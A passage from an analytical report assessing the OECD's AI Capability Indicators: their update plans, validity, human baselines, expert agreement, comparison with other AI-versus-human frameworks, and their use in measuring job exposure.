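The evidence to October 2025 therefore supports the ratings of 2 for manipulation and 2 for robotic intelligence better than any of the others. Cheaper components could change this quite quickly, because more laboratories could then afford to experiment and collect data. Driving is a partial exception, since cars that drive for an hour and a half without help are well beyond a delivery robot on a mapped route. But they succeed only 50% of the time, and driving is one specialised field, so this is not a dependable level for robots in general.

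### The updating plan and what has come of it

In the blog post on the June 2025 release, the OECD team wrote that the ratings already needed updating to cover the AI systems of 2025. The OECD had planned regular updates. Its staff would watch for better results on the benchmarks already linked to the scales and search the scientific literature for new benchmarks. They would then use the results to rate AI on each scale, and the OECD's network of AI researchers and psychologists would check the ratings. The method was to be ready by the end of 2025.

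| Plan | Date the OECD set | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated ratings | Beginning of 2026 | None published |
| Monthly survey of an expert panel | Recruitment in 2025, launch in 2026 | No results on the project's page |
| Work on anticipating breakthroughs | First effort in 2026 | None published by the project |
| Workshop on missing tests | 2026 | No mention on the project's page |
| Development of new tests | 2027 | Not yet due |
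| Online repository of evaluations | June 2025 | Launched with the report |

The project's page is mainly a list of publications and talks, so the OECD may have held a workshop or begun recruiting experts without recording it there. New ratings would be harder to miss. The team's other publications since the beta, including a November 2025 case study on writing, explain the scales or apply them to work and education. A small team can't do everything at once, but applying the scales before updating the ratings means that any out-of-date rating carries over into the analyses that depend on it.

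The monthly survey would be most useful for the scales with the least evidence. The OECD wants the panel to report on capabilities that public benchmarks don't cover, and to give early warning when researchers start working on problems that used to be too hard. In social interaction, for example, the panel could say whether specialists still think the rating of 2 is right, even without a new test. The survey would also show how opinion changes over time.

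To anticipate breakthroughs, the OECD planned to ask groups of experts to review the field's main research plans and identify which missing capabilities might soon improve sharply. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* comes closest to this, drawing on expert interviews and a review of open questions about memory, robots, creativity and self-monitoring. However, its four scenarios extrapolate trends to cover a wide range of futures, from a plateau to AI that broadly surpasses people. It treats all four as plausible and deliberately assigns them no probabilities. A ministry that wanted to know which scale was likely to change next would need the narrower expert review the OECD planned.

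AI researchers can submit benchmarks and other evaluations to the online repository for any capability on the scales. The OECD and its expert group decide whether a submission is suitable for a future update. This review is needed because researchers may submit tests on which their own systems do well. It also means a submission doesn't affect the published ratings until the OECD issues new ones.

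How often the OECD needs to update its ratings depends on the measure used. At a doubling time of seven months, the software horizon more than triples in a year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean a 17-fold increase in a year. The OECD's levels are meant to change much more slowly, since each step represents a breakthrough, and even a 17-fold increase might not change a single rating. But by June 2026 the OECD still had not rated o3 or DeepSeek's R1, both released before the beta.

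## Do the scales measure what they claim to measure?

A scale has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. A history exam with long, difficult texts and easy questions, for example, may mostly measure reading. Validity also depends on what people conclude from the marks, so the same exam could be a poor measure of historical knowledge but a decent measure of reading.

Readers may conclude from an OECD rating that AI has moved up a step in one domain, that it is a certain distance from human ability, or that it has come further in one domain than in another. The scales are best suited to showing progress within a domain and worst suited to comparing domains.

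The OECD has itself published much of the criticism of its scales. Its June 2025 report lists weaknesses that the peer review identified, including inconsistent human baselines, overlapping domains and a lack of tests for some abilities. The OECD also admits that the scales are inconsistent about hallucination, and explains why every rating came out at 2 or 3.

Four other objections are inferences from the wording of the scales and from how the experts rated AI. Readers may mistake the levels for stages of human ability. Some of the top levels describe things no person can do. A single level can hide very different strengths, and the June report doesn't show how often two experts would choose the same level. The outside research below covers comparisons between AI and people in general, but much of it also applies to the OECD's scales.

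### Difficult for AI or difficult for people

The OECD ordered the levels by how difficult the tasks are for AI, and the order is often different for people. On the knowledge scale, financial accounting and computing statistics are level 1 tasks, and household chores are a level 4 task. By the OECD's rule, AI at level 4 can also do what the lower levels describe. This doesn't hold for people, because a teenager who can tidy a kitchen may be bad at statistics. It may not hold for jobs either, since a home help needs level 4 knowledge and perhaps very little level 1 knowledge.

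The order of the levels comes mainly from AI research, though psychology shaped the choice of domains and some of the dimensions within them. Some readers have nonetheless taken the levels for human stages. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*, a page on a European Union website, calls them a "developmental scale" and says they reflect insights from human developmental psychology. A reader of that page might reasonably picture AI at level 2 in social interaction as a small child. But GPT-4o was at level 2 because it had a strong social memory and no body or sense of identity, which is nearly the reverse of a toddler.

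*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some idea of how often the order of difficulty differs between people and AI. It places groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models, which only works if the same tasks are difficult for both. The main analysis leaves out 8 of 38 benchmarks because they didn't meet this condition, and the ones it keeps are mainly technical and scientific. The OECD can't leave out such cases, and four of its nine domains concern social interaction, vision or robots, where the mismatch is probably larger.

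Ordering the levels by difficulty for AI is still the right choice for tracking AI. A scale based on human difficulty would put master-level chess far above unloading a dishwasher, and computers would have reached most of its levels decades ago without being able to do kitchen chores. The problem arises when a reader uses the same levels to describe people.

### Which human?

If level 5 means full human ability, it matters which humans the OECD has in mind. The level descriptions vary on this even more than the OECD's contrast between average people and experts suggests. The table's second column summarises what the OECD requires at level 5, and the third is an inference about who could do it.

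| Scale | Required at level 5 | People who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Learn any language on the spot from a small dataset | Probably nobody |
| Social interaction | Unlimited social memory; instant solutions in the most complex situations | Nobody |
| Problem solving | Solve problems that cross fields such as science, law and medicine | A team of specialists |
| Creativity | Match world-class creators | Very few people |
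| Metacognition and critical thinking | Manage trade-offs between goals, resources and skills, and know when to delegate or give up | Many adults |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Do scientific research, argue legal cases | Trained professionals |
| Vision | Cope with every variation a person might encounter | Most sighted people |
| Manipulation | Match a skilled human under strict time limits | Skilled workers |
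| Robotic intelligence | Drive in varied and changing surroundings, assist disabled people at home | Many adults |

The creativity scale includes both kinds of baseline. A system at level 4 has the creativity of the general population, which is one level below the top, whereas the vision scale puts an ordinary person at the top. A rating of 4 would therefore mean that a system matches most people in creativity but not yet in vision.

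The level 5 entries for language and social interaction conflict with the OECD's own rule that the scales end at human equivalence. An AI system with the social skills of the most tactful person would still fail level 5, because it requires unlimited memory, which no person has. One could read "human ability" collectively, as everything that some person somewhere can do. This would help with problem solving, where specialists can work together, but no group of people has unlimited memory either. "Unlimited" may just be loose wording.

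The wording also makes the OECD's proposed benchmark for AGI, level 5 on all nine scales, stricter than its own definition of AGI. The OECD criticises Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI, a system that outperforms 100% of humans, as abstract and hard to measure, but unlimited social memory is no easier to measure.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. On its scale, which uses only the benchmarks where human and AI difficulty roughly match, the average person scores 0.55, people with advanced education in another field score 1.54, specialists score 2.54, and top performers, such as Fields Medal winners in mathematics, score 4.53. The top performers are therefore as far above the specialists as the specialists are above the average person. An AI system that scored 2 would be superhuman if the baseline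 were the average person and well short of human level if it were top performers, even if everyone agreed on what the system could do.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues more broadly that claims of "human-level" AI depend on which benchmark is used and which people are compared. It proposes defining each level by the share of the human population that could succeed at a task of that level. Applying this directly to the OECD's scales would reorder them. For example, unloading a dishwasher would fall from level 4 to the bottom of the manipulation scale, because nearly everyone can do it.

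The OECD could instead keep the order of its levels and state roughly what share of adults can do the typical tasks at each one. Its survey of adult skills already gives comparable information for literacy and numeracy. The OECD's plans allow the baselines to differ deliberately between scales. This could make sense, since it is natural to compare a robot driver with ordinary motorists and a robot surgeon with surgeons, but each scale would have to name its comparison group.

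### Hallucination on four scales

The scales contradict each other most clearly on hallucination. The table combines the OECD's level descriptions with its stated reasons for its LLM ratings.

| Scale | Where the problem appears | Effect on how the experts rated LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Correct meanings at level 3, critical thinking at level 5 | LLMs only just reached level 3 |
| Problem solving | No level description mentions it | A main reason LLMs fell short of level 3 |
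| Metacognition and critical thinking | Critical evaluation of one's knowledge at level 3 | A reason LLMs stayed at level 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Resolved at level 5 | None; LLMs were at level 3 |

Suppose an LLM could reliably tell what it didn't know and said so instead of making something up, but was otherwise like the models of 2024. It would have overcome one of the two obstacles to level 3 on the metacognition scale, but would still struggle with the other, unfamiliar information. Its language rating would stay at 3 but be more secure. The experts would lose their main reason for calling LLMs brittle in problem solving, though the model might still be weak at the harder kinds of problem.

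The model would remain at level 3 on the knowledge scale, even though it had solved a problem that the scale reserves for level 5, because level 4 requires learning through interaction with the world. A ministry might therefore see no change or a breakthrough, depending on whether it followed the knowledge scale or the metacognition scale.

One could read the scales as describing different degrees of the same ability. People who examine their own knowledge critically still misremember things, so a system could reach level 3 in metacognition and still hallucinate occasionally until it reaches level 5 in knowledge. This is a fair reading of the level descriptions, though it doesn't explain why the same flaw kept LLMs out of level 3 in problem solving but not in language.

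The OECD doesn't use this defence. It concedes that the scales may need harmonising, but also argues that they are useful for reminding the public that hallucination is one challenge among many. That is true, but it doesn't excuse the inconsistency, because the scales could list many challenges and still be consistent about each one.

Placing hallucination at the same level on every scale would be the simplest fix, but probably not the best one. An LLM that invents a court case may have stored the facts badly, failed to detect that it was guessing, or had no way of checking. These are separate weaknesses, and developers may fix them at different times. The OECD could instead assign each weakness to a single scale and place it there only once.

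### Why every rating is a 2 or a 3

The OECD accepts that AI ratings cluster at levels 2 and 3 because of how its experts built the scales, with past achievements on the lower levels and remaining problems on the upper ones. Level 1 is too low for the best systems by design. Levels 4 and 5 generally describe things that are still difficult for AI to do "consistently and reliably", and a system must perform consistently and reliably to earn a level, so a rating of 4 was almost impossible on the day of publication.

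Whether AI is rated 2 or 3 depends partly on how finely a scale divides past technology. Christian Lebiere gave databases, search engines and LLMs a level each on the knowledge scale, so LLMs are at 3. If he had put databases and search engines together at level 1, the same LLMs would be at 2, with one more level left for future AI. A group using this method in 2015 would probably have placed the AI of 2015 at level 2 or 3 as well. The ratings therefore don't show that AI is about halfway to human ability.

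The evidence for two of the scales depends less on this method. The 120 vision applications were spread over levels 1 to 4, so the vision scale does distinguish between systems, even if the best dependable ones were bound to be rated in the middle. The metacognition levels don't refer to AI, and LLMs were still rated at 2 to 3. The people who wrote them knew roughly what LLMs could do, so this isn't an independent check, but the result was not built into the definitions in the same way.

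The ratings should become more informative with time. Once the levels are fixed, a move from 2 to 3 in manipulation would mean that robots can do something they couldn't do before. But the OECD also plans to revise the scales by adding capabilities, reducing overlaps and changing baselines. If it publishes new ratings only on the revised scales, readers won't be able to tell whether a higher rating comes from better AI or from the revisions. PISA handles a similar problem by repeating some questions from one round to the next. In the same way, the OECD could rate the November 2024 systems again on the revised scales and publish both sets of ratings.

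### Is a 3 in language equal to a 3 in vision?

Equating scores on two different scales requires something measured on both. *Frontier Lag* (2026), for example, examines how far the AI models in academic studies lag behind the best ones, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. The paper's cut-off lies at about the 53rd percentile of the studies. To repeat the analysis on other scales, the paper uses the value at the same percentile on each. This gives 94.7 points on Arena Elo, a rating based on which chatbot answers people prefer, and 5.0 points on an index by the company Artificial Analysis.

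The conversion is possible because all the scales cover many of the same models, whereas the OECD's experts mostly rated different systems on different scales. A robot arm, for example, has no language rating to compare with its manipulation rating. So nothing links level 3 in one domain to level 3 in another. The experts didn't claim that the steps were equal, but listing nine numbers in one column encourages readers to compare them.

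The comparison can mislead in either direction. Bortolaso's notice of the OECD technical report lists creativity as an area where AI lags, although AI is rated at level 3 there, the same as in language and vision. Bortolaso may still be right, since the creativity rating depended on AlphaZero and ordinary LLMs were at level 2, but the ratings alone can't settle this.

Comparability between the scales matters more when the OECD applies them to work. Its 2026 paper on occupations reports that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. This comparison assumes that a one-level gap in language means about as much as a one-level gap in manipulation. If the OECD stated what share of adults can do the tasks at each level, the scales would at least have a common reference, although the order of difficulty would still be different for AI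 than for humans.

### Overlapping domains and mixed levels

The domains overlap a good deal. In the OECD's level descriptions, level 3 of both problem solving and social interaction includes reasoning about other people's intentions, and level 3 of language includes social reasoning. Learning from experience or feedback appears in the upper levels of language, knowledge, vision and robotic intelligence.

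Overlap between the scales isn't always a fault. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists still find it useful to distinguish verbal from spatial ability. Overlap is a problem when two ratings rise together because both scales include the same requirement, rather than because the abilities are connected. The nine ratings then contain less information than they appear to.

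Researchers usually investigate this by measuring many subjects on all the scales and checking which scores move together. Nine ratings from one date, all of them 2 or 3, are far too few for this. The OECD would need to rate a few dozen systems, old and new, on every scale that applies to them. If each chatbot's ratings for social interaction and language were almost identical, those scales would not be separating two capabilities for that kind of system.

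The level on a single scale combines dimensions that may have little to do with each other in a machine. In problem solving, LLMs were at level 3 on one dimension and nearer level 1 on another. The average is 2, which is also the rating for symbolic planners, so the rating would be of little help to an employer choosing between them.

In people, such dimensions usually develop together. Someone who can restate a physics problem in everyday words can normally solve a simple one, so a single physics grade loses little information. The OECD's scales rely on the same assumption for machines, where it often fails.

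The OECD doesn't list this among the indicators' limitations. It could defend the single ratings as easier to understand, since a minister is more likely to remember nine numbers than 40. Publishing the underlying dimensions alongside the nine ratings would serve both readers who want a summary and readers who want detail. The OECD has already analysed several well-known systems on all seven dimensions of social interaction, so part of the work is done.

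### What a test score shows

Tests would not remove all of these problems, because a test can also fail to measure what it is supposed to. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which proposes a rival set of scales, gives the example of the LLM DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That average describes how the model did on one set of questions, but it does not measure a capability. It doesn't show which questions the model will get right, even if one is known to be very easy and another very hard, and it is a poor guide to the model's results on other mathematics tests.

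Tests designed for people may also fail to measure the same ability in an LLM. Psychologists use some of them to find out whether a child has a theory of mind, for instance by asking where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was away. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Kosinski (2024) reported near-human success on such tests, but Shapira and colleagues (2024) found the apparent ability brittle and concluded that LLMs were relying on shallow rules of thumb. A child who passes has normally understood something about other people, whereas an LLM may have learned the pattern of the questions.

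The OECD's experts were right not to take such scores at face value when they rated AI's social interaction at level 2. Their decision is a good argument for using expert judgement alongside tests, since someone has to decide what a score means for a machine.

Hernández-Orallo and Chen graded each question by how much metacognition it demands. If a model answers the less demanding questions correctly and fails the more demanding ones, that pattern is evidence about its metacognition, whereas an average score is not. The method depends on estimating the demands correctly.

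### Judgement without tests

For the upper levels, the OECD relied on experts' estimates "even in the absence of solid performance measures". The value of these estimates depends on what the experts are estimating.

Experts can reliably judge that AI can't yet do something when they regularly see it fail. The November 2024 ratings are mostly judgements of this kind, which is a good reason to trust them more than the lack of tests would suggest.

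Predicting the order of future breakthroughs is harder. Placing one ability at level 4 and another at level 5 implies that AI will master them in that order. The disagreement over hallucination shows that specialists in neighbouring fields expected different things. The predicted order has already proved wrong in places. The language scale puts web-scale knowledge at level 4 and reliably correct meanings at level 3, but LLMs trained on much of the web acquired the knowledge first.

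Expert judgement will be least reliable when AI seems to have reached level 4 or 5. Experts will see impressive demonstrations, often chosen by the developer, and will have to decide whether the system would do as well elsewhere. Until the OECD has tests for these levels, a rating of 4 will need more evidence than the ratings of 2 and 3 did.

Agreement between experts would be one way to show how far we can rely on their judgement, but the June report gives no figure for it. A raw percentage would not be enough, because the ratings are so close together that experts would often agree by chance. Suppose two experts each rate nine domains and, like the OECD, give four 3s and five 2s. If they assigned the ratings at random, they would still agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the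 chance agreement. If the experts agreed on seven of the nine domains, kappa would be 0.55, which is moderate. If they agreed on five, it would be 0.10, hardly better than chance. Because a change of opinion on two domains could move kappa that far, nine ratings are too few to tell whether experts read the scales in the same way.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of job tasks, is an example of fuller reporting. It scores O*NET tasks by how far they consist of carrying out work or judging it, and checks the scores against those of human coders. The comparison supports the task-level scores, but the paper also reports that people used the scale in substantially different ways. Two coders can, for example, rank the same tasks in the same order while one gives much higher scores throughout. The paper provides all four coders' original workbooks and warns against treating their average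 as the truth.

A difference of this kind would do more damage on the OECD's scales. If one panel were consistently a level more generous than another, the two would rank the domains identically but disagree about every rating. Jobs that need level 3 would then be within AI's reach according to one panel and out of reach according to the other. If two panels independently rated 12 systems on every applicable scale, they would produce up to 108 pairs of ratings, enough to show whether such a bias exists and which level descriptions need rewriting.

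## How do other comparisons of AI with human abilities differ?

The OECD's experts rated AI directly, while other researchers rate the test questions, adapt intelligence tests for machines, or plan to give AI and people the same tasks. These comparisons cover less than the OECD scales and mostly leave out robots, but outsiders can check some of them more easily.

### Rating the questions instead of the AI

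In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues describe ADeLe, a method that rates test questions on 18 scales from 0 to "5+". A level describes how much a question demands, not how good an AI system is. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A question about where a character will look for an object that somebody moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

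The method turns these levels into a description of an AI model in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a written rubric for each scale and assigns every question its 18 levels. The researchers did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot the model's success rate against the level, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit an S-shaped curve.
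4. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it should get half of the questions right.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left the ability at 4.3.

ADeLe divides metacognition into much the same three demands as the OECD's metacognition scale. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote that scale, are among Zhou's co-authors, as is Patrick Kyllonen, who co-wrote the OECD's problem-solving scale.

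Unlike the OECD in its June report, Zhou's team measured how closely its raters agreed. Five people rated a sample of questions, and their average agreement was 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. They then reached a consensus using the Delphi method, and the levels GPT-4o assigned agreed with it at 0.86.

The levels also help to explain results that look contradictory. A small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 solved 90.5% of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but only 13.3% of the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but a typical GSM8K question requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and a lower level in logic, while the hard OlymMATH questions require about level 4, and sometimes 5, on several scales.

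The team then trained a simple program to predict from a question's levels whether a particular model would answer it correctly. The program's score is how often it rated a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar material but dropped to 0.69 on new benchmarks.

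This is good evidence that the levels capture something real about the questions, but the predictions got worse for the reasoning models in particular. According to the preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The June report has no comparable test of whether the OECD's levels predict success on new tasks.

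The method is also harder to explain than the OECD's. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, says the method predicts the performance of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B with about 88% accuracy and works even on unfamiliar tasks. The nearest figure in the research is 0.88 for GPT-4o, but this is a score of the kind described above, not a percentage of correct predictions, and it applies to familiar questions. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o's score was 0.83.

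ADeLe currently covers only text, so it can't rate robots or vision systems. It has few good questions above level 5, and only about 300 that mainly test understanding of other minds.

### A percentage score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. To decide which abilities this includes, the paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores rise and fall together in people. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and many narrower ones.

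The researchers chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score". A system with 100% would be an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
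| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 10 came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in this assessment, and 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling what a user said the day before.

The table gives more detail about memory than the OECD's ratings. The OECD gave LLMs a single rating of 3 for knowledge, learning and memory, while GPT-5 got 9, 0 and 4 out of 10 for three separate abilities in that area. But the OECD's level descriptions specify what is missing, and the overall score of 57% alone gives no information about memory.

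Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede that a system could total 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

They also warn that developers can hide a weakness by compensating with a strength. For example, a model with a huge context window can read all of a project's documents each time it starts work. This looks like remembering the project, but over weeks of work it becomes expensive and eventually fails.

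It is harder to know whether intelligence tests for people measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that evidence for the theory in humans can't settle this, and that the choice of weights needs to be disclosed as a separate decision. The table supports this concern, because a person with perfect marks in mathematics and no ability to form new memories would be extremely unusual. The theory is still a sensible checklist of what to test.

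Hendrycks and colleagues also use no fixed set of questions. They describe the tasks, give examples and leave people to grade the AI by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the test, but another grader could arrive at a different total, so the 57% is one team's estimate.

### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework (2023) classifies AI by how well it performs and how general it is. Performance runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, which outperforms all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of this classification, in which level 4, "Virtuoso", means performing at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo had reached this level as narrow systems, but no general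 system had.

DeepMind's grid avoids a problem with the OECD's creativity scale by keeping generality separate. The OECD rated AI 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo that only plays board games. On DeepMind's grid, such a program could be at level 4 without affecting the rating of general AI. But DeepMind doesn't explain how to determine a general system's percentile, or on which tasks.

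*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare AI with human abilities that divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

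Testers would give an AI system a range of tasks for each faculty and keep the tasks private, so that developers couldn't train on them. An independent body would check both the tasks and the results. A large group of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

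This proposal has the most rigorous design of the group, but it is the only one that has not yet produced results. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and the researchers see large gaps in existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

A profile of this kind would still need careful reading, because a system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would be better than a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. Any definition that requires a system to pass every domain at once is therefore stricter than it seems.

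Burnell and colleagues do not treat creativity as a separate faculty. They consider it too subjective to isolate and suggest that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They test related abilities instead, such as switching between ways of thinking. The OECD kept creativity as a scale and had to rate AI on it without a comprehensive test. Both choices have drawbacks, but a ministry of education would probably want creativity included.

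They also recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools. This matches how people use AI, but if a chatbot can search the web, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. At a minimum, they require giving the human participants the same tools.

### Five frameworks compared

| Framework | What is rated | Who or what rates it | Human sample tested? | Can outsiders repeat it? | Readable for a policy maker? |
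|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | The best AI in each of nine domains | Experts | No common sample | Not closely; the ratings depend on the experts' judgement | Yes, plain descriptions |
| ADeLe | Test questions, then individual LLMs | GPT-4o rates the questions; answers determine the LLM's ability | No; five people checked the question levels | Yes, with public rubrics and software | Only with help |
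| Hendrycks and colleagues | One system on ten abilities | People, by hand | No | Yes, but graders may differ | Yes, but the total can mislead |
| *Levels of AGI* | A system's performance and generality | Researchers' judgement | No, though the levels refer to percentiles | Only roughly | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | One system on ten faculties | Test scores | Planned | Through an independent body, since the tasks are private | Yes, as percentiles |

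ADeLe is the most repeatable of these comparisons. *Scales++* (2025), a paper on choosing smaller sets of test questions, has already reused ADeLe's rubrics for 16 dimensions, also with GPT-4o as the rater. Repeating the ratings exactly depends on OpenAI keeping GPT-4o available. A different model might rate some questions differently, but researchers could check its ratings against the five people's consensus.

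The OECD framework has broader coverage than the other four and is easier to read. It is the only one with full scales for handling objects and for robots that act on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, and Burnell and colleagues include control of a body only as one of many forms of output. A labour ministry that relied on either would learn little about what AI can do in warehouses or care homes.

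The OECD could combine these strengths by publishing rubrics for grading individual tasks, as ADeLe does, and giving some of the tasks to a sample of adults, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Its metacognition scale already uses graded questions. The ratings would still be in plain language, and outsiders could check how the OECD reached them.

### Could level 5 on every scale define AGI?

The OECD argues for using level 5 on all nine scales as an AGI benchmark, partly because AI progress is uneven. It expects AI to keep advancing at different speeds in different domains, and cites research that calls this a "jagged frontier". Nine separate ratings show this unevenness. If AGI requires level 5 on every scale, a strong result in mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory, whereas it can in an AGI score that adds up points.

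Including robots is a more debatable advantage. The OECD's definition of AGI mentions only cognitive and social abilities, but its benchmark also requires level 5 in manipulation, which includes tasks such as helping a person get dressed. An AI that did every kind of office work and research as well as people could therefore meet the OECD's definition of AGI but fail its benchmark.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the term is for. Studies of the future of work have good reason to include manual skills, since many jobs need them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. The OECD's benchmark falls between the two ideas, and it would be clearer if the OECD published one result for the cognitive and social scales and another for all nine.

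A more serious problem is that each rating describes the best AI in its domain, so nine different systems could together reach level 5 on all nine scales without any of them being generally intelligent. They might include a chatbot that can't see and a robot that can't hold a conversation. To rule this out, the benchmark would have to require a single system to reach level 5 on every scale, and the OECD would have to start rating individual systems across all the domains, as the other frameworks do.

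The top levels lack tests, so experts would also have to rely largely on judgement to confirm a claim of AGI, under great commercial and political pressure. This is less of a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues because they set a lower standard. Many of their tasks are easy for an educated adult, so suitable tests already exist, but AI could still solve only about half of them in 2025.

The missing tests matter much less when a government wants to reject a claim that a system is an AGI by this standard. Confirming the claim requires good evidence on all nine scales, but rejecting it requires only one scale on which the system clearly falls short, and experts can often see this without a formal test. A company's claim to have reached AGI in 2024 would have failed on robotics alone.

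A system that falls short of AGI isn't necessarily safe. The OECD suggests that, as long as AI remains below level 5, governments can weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence instead of conjecture. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, including systems that can carry out complex cyberattacks or design a pandemic pathogen. An AI system doesn't need social or manual skills to attack a power grid, so its ratings on those scales wouldn't measure this danger.

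## How does the OECD turn the scales into a measure of job exposure?

The OECD decides which level an occupation requires on each of the nine scales, compares it with the level AI has reached, and combines the gaps into one number, the AI Capability Gap Index. A low score means AI is close to having the capabilities the occupation requires. The OECD calls such an occupation more exposed, meaning that AI could in principle affect much of its work, though the jobs won't necessarily disappear.

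The OECD published the index in May 2026, about a year after proposing the method. Its summary of the paper explains the general idea but omits who assigned the levels to occupations, the exact formula and the date of the AI ratings. The published scores help narrow down the possibilities and also raise some doubts about the levels.

### From the proposal to the index

The method first appeared in the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, a chapter of the June 2025 report. An analyst can link the scales to work by rating a whole occupation or by rating its tasks one at a time. In both cases, the analyst compares the job description with the level descriptions and decides which level a worker needs to do the work effectively.

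The OECD proposed starting with O*NET because it is one of the most extensive databases of its kind, and because many other countries use classifications that borrow from it or that researchers have compared with it. A mapping to O*NET can therefore be somewhat useful outside the United States. The OECD also wanted to cover ESCO, the European classification of skills, competences, qualifications and occupations.

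The OECD planned for job experts to set the levels for a representative sample of the work, and for AI-based and statistical methods to extend their judgements to the rest. It considers full automation possible when AI has every capability a job requires. If AI has only some of them, the OECD expects people to work with AI and supply the capabilities it lacks. An employer planning for this would need to see all nine gaps, because the total doesn't show which abilities are missing.

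OECD staff describe the November 2025 technical report as outlining a new method for studying AI's effect on the demand for skills. In a notice of the OECD volume, Bortolaso calls its measure the "AI Catch-Up Index" and says that it links the scales to occupational data to show which human abilities are most open to automation. Both names describe the same gap, since AI has the most catching up to do where the gap is largest. The emphasis may also have changed, because Bortolaso describes the Catch-Up Index as being about abilities, while the 2026 index ranks occupations.

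The OECD planned to present a database of AI's implications for occupations, with first findings, at a session on 1 April 2026. The session's announcement, *AI’s Implications for work* (2026), also describes the indicators as a way to track trends in AI adoption. The indicators are poorly suited to that, because they describe what the best AI can do, not whether any employer uses it.

On a European Commission web platform, the project listed two priorities for 2026: keeping the indicators up to date and linking AI capabilities to job tasks and skills. The May paper delivered part of the second by covering occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists task analysis among the possible extensions, along with scenarios, macroeconomic models and assessments of individual countries.

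### Who decides what a job requires?

Rating 900 occupations on nine scales takes 8,100 judgements, or 24,300 if three people rate each occupation. The OECD had ten months between publishing its proposal and the April session, and the project's page lists no separate report on a survey of job experts. The OECD probably used AI or statistical methods to set many of the levels, as it had planned, but it doesn't say so in its summary.

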